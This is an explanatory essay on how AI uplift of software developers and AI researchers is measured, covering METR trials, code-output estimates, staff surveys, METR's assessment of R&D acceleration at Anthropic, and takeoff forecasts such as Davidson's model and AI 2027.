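Timing the tasks had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

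Researchers can compare two AI models so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from changing models, but the task has a clear score, which suits AI well. The pilot also didn't measure how either model compares with no AI.

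### Faster at which tasks?

Even a perfect measurement of time saved can be misleading, because AI changes what people choose to do. A METR note from May 2026 gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each, both before and after AI.

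Before AI, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. With AI, it is 4 of each. There are three ways to describe the gain:

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster AI makes the old day's work | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more valuable the day's work has become | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| How much longer the new day's work would take without AI | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 |

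Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the other two. It is the measure that matters most for AI progress, but people who say how much faster AI makes them are often reporting the measure in the last row.

That row can greatly exaggerate the gain. METR researchers use the name "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes to build and would have taken months without AI, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

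A METR researcher analysed 5,305 records of colleagues' work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, using an AI judge to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the largest savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. But for one person whose work the researcher checked more closely, about 47% of the estimated hours came from tasks that person wouldn't have done without AI. The researcher therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the actual speedup.

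### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR took a different approach, using Anthropic's report that its staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and the value of their work depends on code and everything else as it did for the engineer, then eight times as much code with the same amount of everything else gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

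Anthropic compares today's output with 2021–2025 in the introduction to its report, but with 2024 in a later passage, where it also says that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which fits the later passage. Including 2025 in the baseline wouldn't change the result much. Output was already climbing that year, so the increase since 2024 would be more than eightfold. But output had reached only 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025, so the increase would be at most about tenfold and the uplift at most about 3.2.

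The square root assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. The answer barely changes even if code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, because researchers also choose how to spend their time.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so extra code is of limited use without more of everything else. Researchers then reduce their coding time to 17% of their day. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times as fast. They also have 1.66 times as much time for everything else. The earlier formula for this elasticity, 2KL/(K + L), gives 2 × 8 × 1.66/(8 + 1.66), or about 2.75.

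If the elasticity is 2, researchers replace much of their other work with coding and spend 83% of their time on code. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast. They do about a third as much of everything else, and their uplift is 2.9.

The table gives Kwa's results for a wider range. The last column applies the same model to a case where we know only that an hour of coding produces eight times as much code.

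| Elasticity | Implied coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift if total code rises 8 times | Uplift if code per hour rises 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Total code is the better guide because it already includes researchers' decisions about how much coding is worth doing. The close agreement is also partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and 8 is close to that.

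Uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With an elasticity of 1, uplift is 2 if that share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked.

### Wordy code and code nobody needed

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If staff produce only four times as much useful code, uplift falls to 2.

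AI might use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and give an uplift of 2.1. AI probably also helps less with high-stakes code. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's original estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 if the extra lines are also corrected for.

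AI tools also produce code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Nate Rush, who helped lead METR's first trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Staff would then produce only about 2.7 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6.

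Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newest models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. This answers the objection about wordiness well, but it doesn't address barely useful code, which is more tempting to write when AI makes it take less effort.

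Kwa estimates an overall uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would add to that. For example, if AI made all other work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.8 would become 3.2. An uplift of 2 or more at Anthropic seems more likely than not, but Rush's objection is strong enough that 1.6 wouldn't be surprising.

### What people say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

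Estimates of AI uplift depend heavily on how uplift is defined. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as equivalent to having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. This is more valuable than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate. It is also a much stronger claim than that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Under the strict definition, the post's best guess is an uplift of only about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

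In a larger survey between February and April 2026, METR asked about value and speed separately. Among 349 technical workers, the median reported speedup was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

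Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative. But the same people also estimated how their uplift was changing. The median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027, a rise of 54% in the first year and an expected rise of 25% in the second. If they had expected the first year's percentage growth to continue, the median for March 2027 would have been about 3.1.

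METR has also criticised a smaller Anthropic survey, which asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

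The survey's wording may have pushed people towards low answers, since the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied the model was more capable. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

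The survey didn't measure uplift, but a coarse scale and leading wording would distort the results of an uplift survey just as easily. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, rather than asking employees how much faster they are. That seems sensible, though managers may be as impressed by large amounts of code as employees are.

### Teams that build tools for themselves

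Each of these estimates is a single multiplier. Some people use AI to build tools for their own work, then use those tools to build better ones. Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded Google Docs, describes teams that work this way in *Hyperproductivity* (2025). The teams say their productivity rises every week, and Newman knew of at least three such teams.

One of Newman's examples is the entrepreneur Jesse Vincent, who stores working methods for Claude as skills, including an early one for creating skills. When Vincent describes a new method, Claude writes it up as a skill and checks that other AI agents fail at a sample task without it and succeed with it. If Vincent's products are level 1, the skills are level 2 and the skill for creating skills is level 3. At Microsoft, a team uses a toolkit called Amplifier to build tools that improve Amplifier, and an engineer on the team called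 the result "a type of exponential productivity".

Newman believed these people's gains were real but doubted they would spread quickly. As far as Newman knew, they all worked on small, new projects and chose tasks that suited their tools. They were also unusually good programmers, and several people described this way of working as exhausting. Newman had no measurements of the gains. After METR's first trial, a team's own impression that it gets faster every week is weak evidence.

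The largest project the Amplifier team had reported working on was Amplifier itself. That may be a sound strategy, because in the fixed-price model the best plan is also to spend most of the time on tools and leave the final work until the end. But a team that just enjoys making tools can look the same for a long time.

One objection is that heavy users of AI build things they would never otherwise have needed. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. An earlier internal survey, cited in METR's transcript analysis, found that 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. Some of this work is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

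AI can make it worthwhile to build tools that nobody would have built by hand, but the building time saved greatly overstates their value. Suppose a researcher has 250 working days and could build a tool that makes the rest of her work 2% faster. If building it by hand takes ten days, it isn't worth doing, because in the remaining 240 days she would do only about 245 days' worth of work at her old speed. If AI cuts the building time to one day, she does about 254 days' worth in the remaining 249. Her output for the year rises by 1.6%, even though AI made building the tool ten times as fast.

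Small gains can still compound. If she could find 200 such tools, each taking a day to build and adding another 2%, she could spend 200 days building them and 50 days on the logs, and produce more than ten times as much as she would without them. That works only if the gains don't shrink, so she should build tools for whatever is currently slowing her down. Anthropic did something like this when people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and the company estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

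### How to tell whether the gains compound

Researchers could run a version of the swap test on one of these teams. They would save the team's tools at the end of each month, give each month's set to similar developers with the same AI model, and time them as they built the same new tool. Suppose the job takes 10 hours with no special tools, 8 hours with the tools from March, 6.4 with those from April and 5.1 with those from May. Each month of tool-building cuts the time by about another 20%, which is compounding. If the times were instead 8, 7.5 and 7.4 hours, most of the improvement would have come in the first month. Researchers could adapt METR's fixed-task pilot for this test by randomly assigning tools instead of models.

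The researchers would have to keep the model the same, because a team whose tools have stopped improving will still get faster when a better model comes out. They would also have to count the time the team spent making its tools. METR's transcript analysis does this awkwardly. It counts the time people spend setting up agents as time worked but not as output, so someone who spends January building excellent tools will look slow that month and fast the next.

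Nobody seems to have published such a test. Anthropic's quarterly code figures are the closest substitute, and by Kwa's method they imply uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 in three successive quarters. Uplift rose about 50% between the first and second quarters and less than 20% between the second and third, although the last figure probably covers only part of its quarter. Anthropic's staff also got better Claude models during that period, so the figures don't separate the effect of the staff's own tools from that of the models.

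## Measured acceleration inside an AI company

Even a perfect measure of researcher uplift would leave out much of what sets the pace at an AI company, such as the wait for experiments and training runs. The R&D speed-up, the factor by which overall AI progress accelerates, reflects those delays. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates this speed-up.

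### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

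METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

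METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7× (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) out of the total 1.9×. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also put AI's contribution at 1.7× in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

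According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If the estimate is right, progress roughly doubled while people still ran the most important work. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

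In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97, which is too close to 2 to distinguish given the uncertainty.

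The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the METR figures as showing that the company had already met it. That depends on whether one counts the total speed-up, which is about 2, or only AI's part of it, which is about 1.7.

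### How the index turns test scores into a rate

The estimate comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this has to compare models that took different tests, because a benchmark that was hard in 2024 is often too easy by 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a mathematics index on a comparable scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

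1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Models that took both old and new tests tie the scale together.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 has a 27% chance of getting it right. The chance is 50% at 140, 73% at 150 and 95% at 170. Every extra 10 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so the index works like a logarithm. A straight line on it is more like exponential growth than linear growth. If the line gets steeper once and stays straight, growth is still exponential but faster. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line curve upwards.

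METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that replots the data, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration at Anthropic isn't real. All of these estimates are above 1, but they range from an unremarkable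 change to an enormous one.

The index also gets less reliable as models approach perfect scores. In the example above, raising the success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points of ability, while raising it from 97% to 98% adds 4.2, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. A few badly written questions could shift the result by that much. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In August, Anthropic became less confident in its own estimate because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements (Benzinga, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published two weeks after the assessment, describes a similar problem with public models.

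### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions in general terms, but it said the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

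METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which makes it especially hard to use as evidence about compounding. Readers can't tell whether METR examined the supply of experimental compute and found it ample, or just hadn't seen signs of a bottleneck so far. The second would be much weaker evidence, because a company may not see a limit until it reaches it. The ten-level chain, for example, looks exponential for its first 28 months.

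Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That could well be true, since METR's central estimate rests on more than the index. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing everything would help but might not settle the matter.

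Some details of the process are also reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny takes all of this from METR's own disclosures, which is somewhat reassuring.

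### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold, because their work is only one of several inputs. Cotra tries to estimate how much more, working at METR but without having taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra separates algorithmic efficiency from training compute, since capability depends on the product of the two. Training compute hasn't been growing faster than before, so all the extra growth must come from better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute each used to triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that growth rate means an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one, so algorithmic progress is three times as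 fast. If two-thirds of the earlier growth had come from algorithms instead of half, it would be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally to algorithmic research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under this assumption, quadrupling labour only doubles research output, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Different assumptions change the answer a lot:

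| Assumption about research | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, elasticity of 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour's share is a third, elasticity of 1 | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal shares, elasticity of 0.67 | 6 times | 42 times |
| Equal shares, elasticity of 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row also implies that an elasticity of 0.5 is too low for AI research if AI labour really did double algorithmic progress while experimental compute grew no faster than usual. That elasticity could still be right if AI also helps researchers get more from each experiment, which would have the same effect as giving them more compute.

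The final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. The human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and now grows ninefold, twice the old growth rate. After six months, it is 1.7 times as high as it would have been on the old path. If r is 1 and doubling research input doubles the pace of progress, the company then needs 1.7 times as much research input as at the start of the speed-up to maintain that pace. With equal shares, that takes three times as much labour, so an initial uplift of 4 has to become 12. After three months, it has to be about 7. Cotra settles on about 10 but calls it very uncertain.

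A tenfold uplift here means that every researcher would work ten times as fast at everything. Redwood Research used the same strict definition when it doubted Anthropic's fourfold figure in April.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally, but this is weak support because developers judged their own speed badly in METR's first trial. Kwa's estimate from code output was only about 2.5-fold for the second quarter of 2026. If labour and compute contribute equally, a 2.5-fold uplift makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

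The two estimates are compatible if uplift rose very quickly between spring and autumn. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. Without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, the same arithmetic gives a labour uplift of about 2 in May and about 6 in November. Anthropic's staff got better models over the summer, so a tripling is possible. But Cotra's calculation would also magnify any error in METR's estimate. If the true AI contribution is 1.3, the implied labour uplift before the last step is only about 2.6, which is in line with the earlier productivity estimates.

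### One step up or a rising rate

METR's figure of 1.9 compares two average rates, so it is consistent with either a one-time jump to a faster steady rate or compounding, in which the rate keeps rising. Cotra assumes compounding when extrapolating to superintelligence within a year, but the figure alone can't support that assumption.

Suppose the index was rising by 15 points a year in October 2025. On one path, the rate jumps to 29 points a year and stays there. On the other, it climbs steadily to 43 by October 2026 and keeps climbing. The table shows the total gain since October 2025 on each path.

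| Date | One jump to a steady rate | A steadily rising rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| April 2027 | 43.5 | 54 | 10.5 |
| October 2027 | 58 | 86 | 28 |

The paths stay within 3.5 points of each other during the first year, which is too close to tell apart with a handful of models. In the data that dprkay replotted, two unreleased models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, which is about half the 3.5-point maximum. The gap between the paths should be large enough to detect by spring 2027, if the benchmarks still work.

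The Mythos models form a larger family than the Opus models before them, so part of the rise may be a one-off jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and adding them raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On that reading, there was both a one-off gain and a lasting increase in speed, but again nothing shows whether the new speed is rising.

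Epoch AI had more data but a similar problem. In April 2026, it tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is stricter than checking how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to, since a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

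Three of the four measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit those three best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't pin down the growth rate. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not have been detectable.

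Reasoning models began to appear in 2024, partway through the period METR used as its baseline. If progress was slower before them and faster afterward, the baseline average is too low a standard for the past year, and the recent speed-up looks larger than it was. METR itself noted that an unusually slow historical rate could make its estimate too high. If the baseline is fair, progress has sped up twice in about two years. Compounding would produce repeated speed-ups, but so would two unrelated advances. The first speed-up came with a new way of training and running models, and may have had nothing to do with AI doing research.

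The causes of the acceleration give the best hint of compounding. METR thought non-AI factors had contributed in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI's contribution has grown, even if the overall rate has stayed flat because the other factors faded. In the case that Lifland and colleagues consider, the extra speed from AI rises from 20% in May to 70% in November. They also argue that each additional index point must recently have raised uplift by a larger factor than the one before, as it would in a strengthening loop. However, these figures depend on METR's tentative 80% and a much rougher idea of the situation in May, so they aren't a measured curve.

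### Naam's case after the METR assessment

About six weeks before METR published its assessment, the futurist and science fiction writer Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expected AI to keep improving far faster than nearly any other technology but saw no sign of a sudden explosion. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and called for better data.

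Naam argued, among other things, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment is good evidence against this, at least for well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and it includes unreleased models that an outsider couldn't have seen in September. It isn't evidence of runaway acceleration, which would require the rate to keep rising.

Naam also argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR found that progress sped up without a matching speed-up in the growth of training compute, which partly answers this argument. But training compute was still growing exponentially. The assessment doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress if its supply of chips stopped growing, the case that matters most for self-sustaining acceleration.

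Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. Both points are compatible with the new evidence, and Cotra relies on them in the last step of the inference. A tenfold uplift that only sustains a doubled rate of progress is an impressive achievement by the AI, but it also suggests how much labour is now needed to keep progress going.

Cotra's number also allows a rough check on the strength of the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* put the threshold at a gain of about 15% in research productivity per index point, assuming that r is 1. If labour uplift went from no uplift to tenfold over the past year's 29 points, it rose by about 8% a point. Labour is only half of research input in Cotra's model, so research productivity would have risen by about 4% a point. If uplift instead went from twofold in May to tenfold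 in November, over about 15 points, research productivity would have risen by nearly 6% a point.

On these figures, the loop would have to be roughly three to four times stronger to sustain itself, which is closer than Naam estimated. But if r is about 2, the threshold is around 7% per point, and the more recent figure nearly reaches it. The calculation also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to one on Epoch AI's. It shows that someone can accept a tenfold uplift and still doubt that the loop sustains itself, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

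The assessment is weakest as a response to Naam's argument that real AI research is harder than benchmarks. METR's main conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader real-world ability. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own results because the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have deliberately trained their models to improve.

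The podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that this limitation matters less for AI research than for most fields. In mathematics, proving a long list of random conjectures may add little understanding. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model better, so persistently trying combinations of known ideas could be very valuable. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified attention, its main ingredient, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Patel cites an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

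This reply is good when a small experiment can settle whether a recipe works, but weaker when the answer appears only in a full-sized training run, or when improving one measure makes the model worse at something nobody tested. The amount of work AI systems do can't settle the dispute either. OpenAI reported that the top tenth of its researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Patel cites this as evidence that AI is speeding up research, while Naam thinks OpenAI's data shows how weak the loop is. The spending shows that researchers are giving the agents much more work, but not how much better the next model will be as a result.

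## Takeoff forecasts and what AI researchers expect

To turn a speed-up into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much work remains. If human researchers would need ten years to reach some level of AI capability, a constant fivefold speed-up gets them there in two. If the speed-up grows along the way, they get there sooner.

### Davidson's compute-based model

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson used compute to measure how far AI is from doing all cognitive work. His model, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, starts from guesses at how much training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to do all of that work, and how much less it would need to do 20% of it. As AI takes over tasks, it raises output in the wider economy, chip research and software research. The extra output pays for more chips and the research makes them more useful, so AI can take over the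 next tasks sooner.

Davidson's median result was 3.6 years from 20% automation to 100%, with full automation in 2045. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the inputs moves the median date for full automation to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in those inputs would also shorten the 3.6-year transition.

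### How AI 2027 gets to one year

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI research is automated within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI system that matches the best human coder in AI research but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. They then estimate how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help or more training compute, and how much the AI at each milestone would speed up software progress.

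| Milestone | Speed-up in software progress | Human time to the next milestone | Median time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

At a constant 25-fold speed-up, 19 years of human work would take about nine months. In the simulation, it takes less than four months because the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during that step. Altogether, 118 years of human work take about one year, which puts the median date for superintelligence in April 2028, but the 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

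The speed-ups are mostly informed guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but software progress only 5 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them. For the superhuman AI researcher, three methods gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24 times. They rejected the first as too high and settled on 25.

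The close agreement between the other two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the company's best. That factor comes from a survey of eight people, and without it both methods would give about 10.

The 19-year estimate is also sensitive to a guess about how long the previous step takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes 10 years of research to build an AI system as good as a company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a superhuman one. The total grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They define the next gap in skill as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which leaves 19 years of further work. If the previous step took 10 years instead of 5, the total would double to 20 years, then double twice more to 80. The next gap would then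 take 60 years of human work instead of 19. With the same speed-ups, that work would take about 11 months instead of less than four.

### Four revisions in a year

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this method with a larger model and moved its median date for full coding automation three to five years later. Its detailed comparison breaks down a five-year gap between the old and new forecasts. About two of those years arose because the new model has AI helping research less before full coding automation. The old model had assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-ups. Another year came from treating experimental compute as an input. The group said these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

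The forecast takeoff also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. The new model focuses on "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. If only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take about 3 months at the old ratio and 26 at the new one.

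The gap between the two forecasts is smaller than that, because the new model also includes growth in compute. In 38% of its simulations, improving taste alone still makes the doublings shorter. Overall, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance within three years.

The new model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight, and criticises the larger model for depending too heavily on "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In most of the simpler model's simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even though the model doesn't rely on full coding automation or superhuman research taste.

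AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much forecasts depend on time horizons. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also decided that AI would need a time horizon of one year, not three, to automate coding. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

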